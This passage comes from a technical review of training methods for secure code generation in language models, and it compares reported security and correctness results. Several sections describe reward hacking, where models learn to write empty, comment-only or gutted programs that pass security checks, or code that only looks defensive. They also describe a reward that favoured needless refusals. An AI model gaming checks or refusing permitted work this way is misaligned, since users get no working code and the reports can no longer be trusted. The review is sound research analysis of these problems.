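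The largest fall, 74 points, came on a task about unsubscribing from a mailing list. The program must look up an email address in a database table and delete it. One completion from the prefix-tuned model ended with this line:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT ?", (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder that keeps the visitor's input separate from the database command, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. But the query doesn't name a table or delete anything. SQL injection is the largest class in SVEN's training data, and fixes for it often introduce placeholders, so training may have made the model more likely to write a placeholder without making it more likely to write the correct query around it. This is a guess from a single example, but it fits the loss function, which rewards the tokens of a fix regardless of whether the finished program works.

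### How both papers can be right

Answers like the comments-only function and the unfinished SQL query help explain the difference between 92.3% and 29.14%, since they raise the kind of rate that measures only security and add nothing to the kind that also requires working code. He and Vechev's 92.3% is correct for the programs they counted, but it does not estimate how often a programmer would get secure, working code. Fu and colleagues show examples of empty and unfinished answers but do not count them, so how much of the difference each kind accounts for is unknown.

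Differences between the tests help explain the 20-point gap between the two security rates. He and Vechev's 18 tasks all came from vulnerability classes in the training data. Of the 91 prompts in CodeGuard+, 58 come from 25 other classes, where SVEN does considerably worse. Fu and colleagues also used two analyzers, while He and Vechev used one CodeQL query per task. The base model's security rate also fell between the two tests, but only from 59.1% to 53.65%.

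The two papers report fairly similar relative losses in correctness from the prefix. On HumanEval, pass@1 fell by 2.3 points from a base of 14.0%, a relative loss of 16%. On CodeGuard+, it fell by 6.94 points from 49.89%, a relative loss of 14%. The original paper had therefore already measured a loss of roughly the right size, but it could not show that some of this loss occurred on the same prompts where the security rate looked best.

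Later researchers have largely accepted the re-test's results. In *CoGATE*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that prefix tuning improves security but reduces functional correctness, and complain that studies of other hardening methods still report security and correctness separately.

### Prefix tuning on other models

CodeGen-2.7B solves about one HumanEval problem in seven on the first attempt, so the SVEN results are now mainly of historical interest. In the broadest follow-up, *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven training methods on eight models with 1 to 16 billion weights. They trained the models on 140,668 Python snippets that they had cleaned with three analyzers and manual review.

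Besides SVEN, the methods included plain prefix tuning with the ordinary training loss, and prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors only at the model's input instead of at every layer. They also included LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds small trained matrices to the frozen weights. The table gives the share of all generated programs that compiled and passed the analyzers, for three of the eight models:

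| Model | Base | LoRA | Plain prefix tuning | Prompt tuning | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 33.1% | 38.1% | 44.4% | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.1% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 68.3% |
| CodeGen2-16B | 67.3% | 74.5% | 79.2% | 80.9% | 72.4% |

Plain prefix tuning beat LoRA on all eight models and SVEN on six. The SVEN result casts some doubt on whether SVEN's special losses help when a large set of clean code is available. But the comparison may be unfair to SVEN, because its losses depend on before-and-after pairs and the training set held only secure code.

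Some of the improvement is also unrelated to security. On CodeGen2-16B, plain prefix tuning raised the share of programs that compile from 86.8% to 94.9%. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss on HumanEval, and CodeLlama's pass@1 rose from 35.1% to 36.7% with plain prefix tuning. But they again measured correctness and security on different problems, and they scored security with analyzers they had used to clean the training data, which favours the trained models. Even by that measure, the models hardly improved on path traversal and hard-coded passwords.

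The two studies also disagree about temperature. With SVEN's secure prefix, He and Vechev got more secure code at lower temperatures, and at 0.1 all but two of their 18 tasks reached 100%. Lee and colleagues got better results at higher temperatures. For CodeGen2-16B with plain prefix tuning, the share of programs that compiled and passed the analyzers rose from 42% at temperature 0 to 86% at temperature 1. They attribute the rise to more varied output, which includes secure patterns that are rare in the training data. Lee and colleagues count code that does not compile as a failure, while He and Vechev exclude it, but this does not obviously explain the conflict, because a higher temperature would normally produce more broken code. Developers should therefore test temperature on the model they are using.

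Outside security research, prefix tuning has lost ground to LoRA. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, explain this by the way a prefix shares attention with the prompt. If α is the share of attention that falls on the prefix, the output of an attention step is

(1 − α) × (output from the prompt alone) + α × (average of the prefix values, weighted by attention)

A longer prefix increases α and a longer prompt decreases it, so when one is much longer, the other has little influence. If every position received equal attention, SVEN's eight prefix positions would get 7.4% of the attention with a 100-token prompt, but only 0.08% with a 10,000-token prompt. Trained keys can attract more than an equal share, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, He and Vechev trained on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, and an agent working in a large repository may read far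 more than that.

Wang and colleagues tested general tasks such as mathematical reasoning, so their results do not contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that prefixes beat LoRA on short security prompts. Wang and colleagues also note that prefix tuning works best when it draws on abilities a model already has, and writing a familiar safe function call is one such ability.

A developer can also apply SVEN's losses without a prefix. For its comparison with SVEN, *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) used them to fine-tune the whole model.

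## Experiments with fine-tuning on secure and insecure code

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* presents SafeCoder, which changes the model's own weights instead of adding a prefix. It is used during instruction tuning, the training stage that turns a model that merely continues text into one that follows requests. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of requests paired with good answers. SafeCoder adds a small set of security examples to this data, so the model learns to follow instructions and avoid certain flaws in one training run.

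### How SafeCoder trains a model

A security example consists of an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable program that does the same job. One example asks for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key, and its two programs differ in a single number:

```python
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # secure
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # vulnerable: the key is too short
```

As in SVEN, a mask m marks the tokens that differ between the two programs, about 9% of them on average. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the secure program and v₁, v₂ and so on those of the vulnerable one, the two security losses are

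L_sec = −Σ mₜ · log P(sₜ)

L_vul = −Σ mₜ · log(1 − P(vₜ))

The likelihood loss L_sec falls as the secure tokens become more probable, and the unlikelihood loss L_vul falls as the vulnerable tokens become less probable. Suppose each key length is one token, and the model gives the vulnerable 1024 a probability of 70% and the secure 2048 30%. L_sec is then −log 0.30 = 1.20, and L_vul is −log(1 − 0.70), also 1.20. If training changes the split to 10% and 90%, both fall to 0.11. SVEN's contrastive loss did a similar job but needed a second, deliberately insecure version of the model, which SafeCoder doesn't need.

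The training program draws examples at random from the combined ordinary and security collections. It minimizes L_sec + L_vul on security examples and L_std, the usual training loss over the whole answer, on ordinary ones.

Mixing in ordinary examples should protect correctness. The security losses cover only the changed tokens, so on their own they would not penalize a model that lost the ability to write the rest of the program. The ordinary examples add that penalty, because L_std rises whenever the model gets worse at producing complete answers. SVEN instead relies on a penalty for departing from the old model, which conflicts with the security terms in the same loss. When the SafeCoder team tried SVEN's losses on the same data with eight penalty weights between 0.2 and 25.6, settings that improved security tended to lower correctness, whereas SafeCoder did well on both.

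The ordinary examples preserve general programming ability, but they offer little practice on the kind of task where the security losses change the output most, because few ordinary requests involve anything an attacker could exploit. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) estimated in *PROSEC* that only about 0.7% of the tasks in a standard instruction collection provoke a known weakness.

### From 145 million commits to 465 examples

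The SafeCoder team replaced most of the hand-checking behind SVEN's training pairs with a pipeline. It started with 145 million GitHub commits and kept about 150,000 whose messages contained security keywords and whose edits were small, at most 40 lines in two files. CodeQL could analyze the repositories for about 25,000 of these. The pipeline accepted a commit only if CodeQL found a given type of flaw before the change and none after it, which left 1,211 fixes. After rebalancing and cleaning, the team had 465 examples from 23 vulnerability classes in six languages. GPT-4 wrote the instruction for each pair.

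Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268. Some combinations of class and language still had few examples, so the team duplicated these at random until each combination had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. In five runs on StarCoder-1B, this oversampling raised the average security rate and made it vary less between runs.

### Results for six models

The fair baseline for SafeCoder is the same model after ordinary instruction tuning, since instruction tuning alone often makes a model better at programming.

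| Model | Security rate, ordinary tuning | Security rate, SafeCoder | HumanEval pass@1, ordinary tuning | HumanEval pass@1, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

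HumanEval pass@1 fell on all six models, by 1.6 points on average, although the team describes the result as security for free. On MBPP, another set of short Python exercises, pass@1 fell on one model, stayed level on two and rose on three.

The security figures come from 60 other prompts, which had no functional tests and covered vulnerability classes in the training set. CodeQL, the tool used to select the 465 training examples, also checked the generated programs for vulnerabilities. When four models were tested on classes outside the training set, SafeCoder clearly raised the security rate of only one.

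Removing the masks, so that the security losses covered every token, lowered the security rate by 12 points on StarCoder-1B and 11 on Phi-2. Removing the unlikelihood loss lowered it by 5 points on StarCoder-1B and more than 10 on Phi-2. HumanEval scores hardly changed in either case.

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, fine-tuned CodeGen2-7B and CodeLlama-7B on repaired C and C++ code from 4,900 vulnerability fixes, using the ordinary loss and no vulnerable examples. Training on whole files raised the security rate, the share of compiled programs that passed CodeQL, by less than three percentage points. Training on just the repaired functions with LoRA raised CodeLlama's rate in C++ from 59.7% to 65.1%, but the share of programs that compiled fell from 82.4% to 67.6%, mostly because of errors such as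 undeclared names. As a result, the number of programs that compiled and passed CodeQL fell from 384 to 343 out of 780. IA3, a lighter adapter, raised that number from 384 to 421 when trained on smaller blocks of code.

Li and colleagues also ran the C++ version of HumanEval and found no significant loss of correctness from fine-tuning. On the security prompts, however, the share of generated code that compiled fell by 15 points, which is direct evidence that HumanEval can miss damage from fine-tuning.

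### Synthetic pairs

Real security fixes are scarce, and many depend on code elsewhere in their project. *HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger model to write the fixes instead. The team started with 2,042 vulnerable programs that older models had generated. They gave GPT-4 each program with CodeQL's report and a hint about the usual remedy, then checked the result with CodeQL. This produced 1,776 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs in Python, C and C++. In a trial on five classes of vulnerability, GPT-4 repaired 43% of programs with no report, 63% with the report and 84% with both the report and the hint.

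HexaCoder fine-tunes with LoRA and SafeCoder's L_sec, but uses neither the unlikelihood loss nor ordinary examples. It also gives the model only the import lines at first, lets it add to them, and then has it complete the code. On a web task, the model might import Flask's `escape` function, which makes it easier to use `escape` a few lines later. For CodeGen-350M, the import step cut the number of vulnerable Python programs from 174 to 81, but it did not help without the fine-tuning.

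| Model | Vulnerable programs, base | Vulnerable programs, HexaCoder | HumanEval pass@10, base | HumanEval pass@10, HexaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 348 | 105 | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| CodeGen-2B | 456 | 65 | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| InCoder-6B | 473 | 215 | 27.7% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 522 | 117 | 70.5% | 72.0% |

These are large reductions, but the counts cover only programs that CodeQL flagged, so a model can also lower them by producing empty or unfinished programs. Hajipour and colleagues measured correctness only on HumanEval. They ran no tests on the training pairs, and they acknowledge that GPT-4's fixes may change what a program does. Secure-Instruct (Li, 2025) also relies on analyzers to check its synthetic data. It generates that data from written CWE descriptions, so it doesn't need a repository containing an example of the flaw.

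*PROSEC* trains models that have already been instruction-tuned, which SafeCoder does not handle. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes tasks likely to lead to a particular security flaw, and the model being trained attempts them. When an analyzer finds a flaw, the model receives the finding and repairs its code. The flawed and repaired versions form a training pair, both in the model's own style, which should limit how much training has to change the model.

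ProSec then uses preference training, in which the model learns to favor one answer over another. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer r, with |w| and |r| tokens, the loss is

Δ = β · [ (1/|w|) Σ log P(wₜ) − (1/|r|) Σ log P(rₜ) ]

L_pref = −log σ(Δ − γ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is small once the preferred answer leads by more than the margin γ, and β sets the scale.

ProSec trains the model to prefer the repaired program on a security task, and the plain program on a similar task without the security risk. For example, cleaning a visitor's text before putting it in a web page prevents cross-site scripting, but the same step in a command-line program can spoil the output. Training on security pairs alone could teach the model to add this step everywhere.

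On 694 prompts, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. When trained on SafeCoder's data, the same models had shares of 44.7% and 40.3%, respectively. On a multilingual HumanEval, a separate set of tasks, average pass@1 rose from 32.4% to 34.2% for Phi-3-mini and from 24.9% to 29.0% for CodeLlama.

Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller amount of ordinary data, keeping only a tenth of the reversed pairs. The model then wrote vulnerable programs 5.9% of the time, far less often than in the main experiment, but its score on the correctness tasks fell from 42.8% before any security training to 15.3%.

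### Preferences on the changed tokens only

ProSec's loss covers every token of both answers, although a secure and a vulnerable program may differ in one line. Localized preference optimization, from Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, puts masks into the preference loss:

Δ = β · [ (1/|w|) Σ mₜ · log P(wₜ) − (1/|r|) Σ m′ₜ · log P(rₜ) ]

L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ (1 − mₜ) · log P(wₜ)

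The masks m and m′ mark the changed tokens in the secure and vulnerable programs. The last term, weighted by α, is ordinary training on the unchanged tokens of the secure program. It has the same purpose as SafeCoder's ordinary examples but uses the security tasks themselves.

The training data are 9,987 Python examples that GPT-4o wrote from lists of known security issues and risky libraries, covering 431 vulnerability classes. Each example includes an explanation of the flaw and its fix, which the model learns to write before the code. CodeQL and Bandit initially found problems in 37.4% of the programs meant to be secure. One round of repair reduced this to 12.7% and two more reduced it to 9.4%, but the extra rounds made the code overcomplicated, and models trained on it did worse.

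Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning on the secure answers, then applies the preference loss. The next table shows results for each stage separately. The first three columns of figures give the share of valid programs that CodeQL or Bandit flagged on SecurityEval, and the last three give pass@1 on the Python part of HumanEval-X.

| Model | Flagged, base | Flagged, after stage 1 | Flagged, after stage 2 | pass@1, base | pass@1, after stage 1 | pass@1, after stage 2 |
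|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2-2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Hasan and colleagues correctly report more secure and more correct code than the base model, but the gain in correctness comes mainly from the first stage. The preference stage lowered Mistral's pass@1 by 8.4 points. On MBXP, their second set of correctness tasks, it lowered pass@1 for all four models, by 0.3 to 3.5 points.

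On StarCoder2, removing the term for unchanged tokens further lowered the share of flagged programs, to 8.0%, but pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. Without that term, models tended to produce incoherent code that analyzers can misclassify as secure. Removing the masks left correctness nearly unchanged at 38.3%, but 32.0% of programs were flagged, about the same as after the first stage.

The study also found less favorable results for SafeCoder. Its published StarCoder2 model still had a flagged share of 49.8% on SecurityEval, and three of the four SafeCoder models did worse than their base models on another prompt set, LLMSecEval. This is partly because Hasan and colleagues counted every flaw in a program, while the SafeCoder team counted only the one each prompt was meant to provoke. SafeCoder's rate of about 90% therefore covers only the expected flaw for each prompt.

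### Adding and subtracting weight changes

All the methods so far fix the strength of the security training before it starts. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, adjust it afterwards. They fine-tune two copies of a model on SVEN's 803 pairs, one to prefer the secure programs and the other to prefer the vulnerable ones. Subtracting the base weights from each copy gives two task vectors, which are lists of the changes that training made to the weights:

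τ_sec = W_sec − W_base

τ_vul = W_vul − W_base

The final model, SecVecCoder, adds the first and subtracts a multiple of the second:

W = W_base + τ_sec − θ · τ_vul

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the vulnerable copy. With θ = 1.5, the weight becomes 0.50 + 0.03 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.56. Changing θ requires no further training, and the finished model runs at essentially its original speed.

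The subtraction works best if the two copies have moved in different directions. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them in similar directions. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the cosine similarity of the two vectors was 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Both copies presumably learned many of the same things, such as the format of the examples. With localized preference optimization the similarity was −0.52, so Wang and colleagues used that loss.

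### Security and correctness on the same programs

The five methods are meant to keep code working in different ways, but task vectors are the only method whose original experiments tested whether the code still worked on the security prompts.

| Method | Training data | What protects working code | Where the original study measured correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 1,268 pairs, mostly real fixes | Ordinary instruction examples | Separate tasks |
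| HexaCoder | 1,776 repaired programs | Masks and a small LoRA update | Separate tasks |
| ProSec | The model's own code and repairs | Plain answers preferred on ordinary tasks | Separate tasks |
| Localized preferences | 9,987 synthetic pairs | Ordinary loss on unchanged tokens | Separate tasks |
| Task vectors | 803 real fixes | The same loss, plus the choice of θ | The security prompts |

None of these losses requires running a program. Reinforcement learning, as in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), can instead score complete programs that the model writes during training.

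Wang and colleagues compared several methods on 17 CodeGuard+ prompts from SVEN's nine classes, using unit tests to check function and CodeQL to check security. Each cell below gives the secure-and-correct rate, followed by pass@1 in brackets, both in percent. The "preferences only" column gives results for the secure copy before any subtraction, so it is a joint test of localized preferences trained on SVEN's pairs.

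| Model | Base | SVEN | SafeCoder | Preferences only | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5 (88.8) | 75.8 (87.3) | 77.9 (84.2) | 70.1 (93.2) | 90.4 (91.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 (81.2) | 64.0 (75.1) | 75.3 (78.4) | 80.2 (97.4) | 96.0 (97.2) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6 (82.9) | 49.4 (68.0) | 69.4 (75.5) | 63.1 (78.6) | 73.4 (80.9) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1 (87.8) | 75.5 (91.5) | 79.3 (89.9) | 64.0 (84.7) | 68.2 (84.2) |
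| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2 (89.4) | 69.4 (84.0) | 64.5 (82.1) | 65.2 (93.4) | 74.8 (89.2) |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2 (88.2) | 62.4 (79.5) | 68.0 (81.9) | 64.2 (82.6) | 70.6 (88.4) |

SafeCoder raised the secure-and-correct rate on all six models, by 10.8 points on average, compared with 4.5 for SVEN. It also lowered functional correctness (pass@1) on five of the six, with an average drop of 4.4 points across all six. This is larger than the 1.6-point drop on HumanEval reported in the SafeCoder paper, although the models and baselines differ.

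Task vectors did better still, with an average gain of 17.3 points and no average loss of working code. But on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B they gained only 2.1 points, well behind SafeCoder and SVEN. The comparison also favors the new method, because Wang and colleagues chose θ = 1.5 and the form of the equation by comparing results on these same 17 prompts, while they ran the older methods with their developers' recommended settings. Each prompt is worth 5.9 points, so a different set could change the ranking. The evidence for the subtraction itself is stronger, because it improved on the preference-trained copy for all six models, by 4 to 20 points.

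## Experiments with reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own programs instead of giving it examples to imitate. Several of the methods in this section use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of programs for the same prompt. If program i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

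Training then makes a program's tokens more likely if the program's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If every program in the group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

### Why a reward for security alone favors empty programs

Suppose the reward is 1 when an analyzer finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. When asked for the image function, the model writes one secure program that works, one function that contains only comments, and two programs with path traversal flaws. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the comment-only function as strongly as the working program. Over many rounds, the model learns to write only comments, because they always get a reward of 1, while its real attempts average 0.6 if 60% of them are secure.

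Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) reported in *PurpCode* that models learned that writing no code is always "secure". They changed the reward to 1 for a response with secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals are rewarded because PurpCode also trains models to turn down requests for malicious code. But on a harmless request, refusing has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the model's chance of writing secure code is below 80%. To counter this, the team used 11,000 security questions on which a needless refusal gets no reward. The reward for secure code doesn't require the code to work. The team tested whether code works only on 46,000 separate coding tasks, which they mixed with 78,000 security prompts.

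Before reinforcement learning, PurpCode fine-tunes the model in a stage called rule learning. This stage trains the model to write an analysis citing the relevant security rules, such as one to load YAML files with `yaml.safe_load`, before answering. In a preliminary experiment, reinforcement learning without this stage was ineffective because the base model couldn't produce good enough analyses to learn from. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval are sets of security prompts that the team scored with analyzers alone, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions of the older correctness tests.

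| Measure | Base | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rate, CodeLMSec | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| Security rate, CyberSecEval | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Secure-and-correct rate, CWEval (Python) | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| pass@1, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| pass@1, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 44 points to the security rate on CodeLMSec but did not raise the secure-and-correct rate on CWEval. Rule learning added four points on CWEval, which probably reflect a single task, since all the CWEval scores in this comparison are multiples of four. Refusals don't explain the gain on CodeLMSec, because the trained model answered more harmless requests than the base model did. Trivial programs might explain part of it, but the security rate doesn't measure whether a program does anything useful.

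The same comparison includes a clearer case of security without usefulness. When Liu and colleagues trained this model with SafeCoder, it reached 97.9% on CodeLMSec but answered only 26% of a set of harmless requests, and its secure-and-correct rate on CWEval fell to 20%. With ProSec, that rate was 56%, slightly higher than with PurpCode.

### SecCoderX: a learned detector and the shape of the original answer

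SecCoderX, from *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, tries to keep code working on the security prompts themselves. Tianyi Wu and colleagues thought unit tests for their 24,000 prompts would be too much work to write. They also decided against using analyzers for the security reward, because analyzers cover a fixed list of flaws, take too long to run on thousands of programs per training step, and often need code that compiles.

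SecCoderX uses a vulnerability detector built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The detector first learned from GPT-4.1's explanations of why pieces of code are or aren't vulnerable, and was then trained with a reward for correct verdicts. During SecCoderX training, it also receives the vulnerability class that each prompt is likely to provoke, so it only has to check for that one.

On four collections of labeled code, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Its average F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 67.9, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3. This is weak in absolute terms, since a detector that flags every program scores 66.7 when half of them are vulnerable.

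The rest of the reward compares each new program with a reference, which is the answer the model gave to the same prompt before training. If Δ is the relative change in the number of lines, the length reward is

- r_len = 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the reference
- r_len = −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter
- r_len = −2 otherwise

A second score, r_tree, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are. A syntax tree represents the structure of code, such as a call inside a loop, and the comparison ignores variable names. The detector's reward r_vul is 2 for a program it considers secure and 0 for any other, and r_fmt is 1 if the response puts the code in a marked block. The total is

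r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_tree)

The last part, the interaction term, is zero for a vulnerable program, so the model gets the largest reward only for code that is both secure and close to the original in length and structure. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical vulnerable reference of 20 lines, assuming plausible similarity values and a detector that is always right.

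| New program | Lines | r_tree | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference again, still vulnerable | 20 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| A repair that adds two lines | 22 | 0.90 | 7.8 |
| Four lines of comments | 4 | 0.00 | −3.0 |
| The vulnerable lines deleted, so that it no longer works | 17 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Twenty lines of comments | 20 | 0.00 | 6.0 |
| A secure rewrite that works | 32 | 0.50 | −5.0 |

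The formula penalizes the short empty program, but deleting the vulnerable lines scores almost as high as repairing them. Deletion was also the most common way of breaking code in Dai and colleagues' review of earlier methods. Comments padded to the right length also score well. The working rewrite scores lowest because it is 60% longer than the reference. The formula multiplies its similarity to the reference by a negative number, so a closer resemblance would lower its score further. The reference may not work either, in which case the reward encourages the model to keep the reference's mistakes.

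In practice, the trained models didn't come to rely on any of these shortcuts. Wu and colleagues measured a secure-and-correct score, in which a secure program scores the fraction of tests it passes and a vulnerable one scores zero. They used real tests from CWEval. CyberSecEval has no tests, so Gemini-2.5-Flash judged how well each program performed its task.

| Model | Joint score, CWEval | Tests passed, CWEval | Joint score, CyberSecEval |
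|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0 → 18.1 | 42.5 → 44.9 | 21.0 → 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.4 → 34.3 | 59.1 → 56.5 | 26.5 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9 → 34.3 | 60.2 → 56.1 | 32.0 → 37.3 |

SecCoderX's headline improvement of about 10% is relative; the absolute gain is 2.0 to 3.5 points, averaged over the two benchmarks. When real tests checked whether the code worked, the joint score rose for two models and fell slightly for the third, but the two that improved passed a smaller share of the tests. SecCoderX still did much better than SafeCoder and ProSec, both of which lowered the joint score on CWEval for all three models. With SecCoderX, pass@1 on HumanEval+ also rose by two to three points.

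Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the reward one at a time on the larger Qwen model. Removing the length reward lowered the security rate by 5.7 points but raised functional correctness by 0.8 points, so the length reward did little to preserve function, which was its purpose. Removing the tree similarity reward lowered functional correctness by 5.6 points but raised security by 2.0 points and the joint score by half a point.

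### Rewards for single tokens and for passed tests

A vulnerability often comes down to a few tokens, such as a missing bounds check, but the rewards above give every token in a program the same credit. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, present SRCode, which gives extra credit to the tokens that make a program safe. A large teacher model reads each program and marks those tokens. It also decides whether the whole program is vulnerable. A token's reward is

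r(t) = r_orig(t) + 0.2 if the teacher marked t + r_global / L if the program is vulnerable

where r_orig comes from a conventional reward model, r_global is a negative number that depends on how serious the flaws are, and L is the number of tokens. The penalty covers the whole program because a flaw is often something missing, which no single token can take the blame for.

A model could exploit this reward by writing code that merely looks defensive. Quan and colleagues capped the penalty at 0.2. If that cap applies to the whole program, a vulnerable program with five marked tokens gains 1.0 and loses at most 0.2. They acknowledge that the teacher's judgment also limits what the model can learn.

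SRCode first fine-tunes the model to detect and repair vulnerabilities, and then applies PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the token rewards. On the C and C++ tasks in CWEval, the secure-and-correct rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was:

| Training | Secure-and-correct rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| PPO with ordinary rewards | 26.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with ordinary rewards | 30.8% |
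| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% |

Ordinary PPO made the model worse both times, although it raised the security rate of the untrained model on CodeLMSec from 75.9% to 84.5%. Token rewards raised both security and correctness on the same programs. In one task, a function must read an array index from a string and return −1 if the index is invalid. The model trained with ordinary PPO wrote code that stopped the whole program on an invalid index, which breaks the specification and lets an attacker shut the program down. The model trained with token rewards wrote code that returned −1.

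The rates in the table all match whole numbers of tasks out of 52, so the gain over the untrained model is probably five tasks. SRCode also improved DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by 7.7 points and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by only 1.9.

Running tests is a more direct way to reward working code. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, define the reward as

R = 0.6 · R_func + 0.4 · R_sec

where R_sec falls from 1 toward 0 as Bandit finds more problems. Small models rarely pass any tests on their chosen tasks, which are programming contest problems, so R_func gives partial credit. A program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. Passing k of T tests adds 0.4 · k/T.

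By this formula, a program that only prints a zero earns 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 without passing any tests. A program that passes every test but gets the worst possible score from Bandit earns 0.6. The partial credit is meant to help a weak model get started, but it gives a trivial program a higher reward than a working one with serious warnings.

The pilot experiment couldn't show whether this matters. Sijwali and Saha tested a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on 20 prompts, and Bandit found no problems in any program. R_sec was therefore always 1, which added 0.4 to every score and didn't favor any program over another. Programs that solve contest problems read and print numbers, so they offer few chances to write a vulnerability. The best version of the model passed at least one test on 1 of the 20 prompts. Sijwali and Saha present the result as a check that the pipeline runs,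 and it provides no evidence that security and correctness rise together.

Even a reward based entirely on tests can reinforce wrong code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from a training set for software engineering agents. Of these, 19.4% passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the task described. Writing better tests automatically is hard, as 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote failed on the correct solution. The audit concerns ordinary bugs, but security tests are also incomplete.

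### SecPI: security reasoning without a security prompt

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such models often have the knowledge to avoid a vulnerability, but their reasoning doesn't address it unless the prompt mentions security. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns a welcome message for a web page. When the prompt only described the task, QwQ 32B inserted the username without escaping it, which allows cross-site scripting. When the prompt asked for secure code, the model's reasoning addressed security, but its code only stripped spaces from the name.

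SecPI uses fine-tuning and needs no reward. It has three steps:

1. A language model searches a general collection of Python exercises for tasks whose solutions could contain a vulnerability. It found 1,327.
2. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, solves each task with a detailed security prompt. The prompt tells it to list the vulnerability classes that might apply, write working code, and then check the code against the list.
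3. The target model trains on R1's reasoning and code, paired with the plain task. The security prompt is gone, so the model learns to reason this way by default.

Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100. After training, QwQ escaped the username in the welcome message without being reminded to. The next table gives results on CWEval. Wang and colleagues report the secure-and-correct rate and the share of working programs that are secure. The pass@1 estimates in the last two columns are the first figure divided by the second. The "D" models are Qwen and Llama models trained to reason using R1's output.

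| Model | Secure and correct, plain prompt | Secure and correct, detailed security prompt | Secure and correct, SecPI | pass@1, plain prompt | pass@1, SecPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 84% | 71% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% | 74% | 63% |
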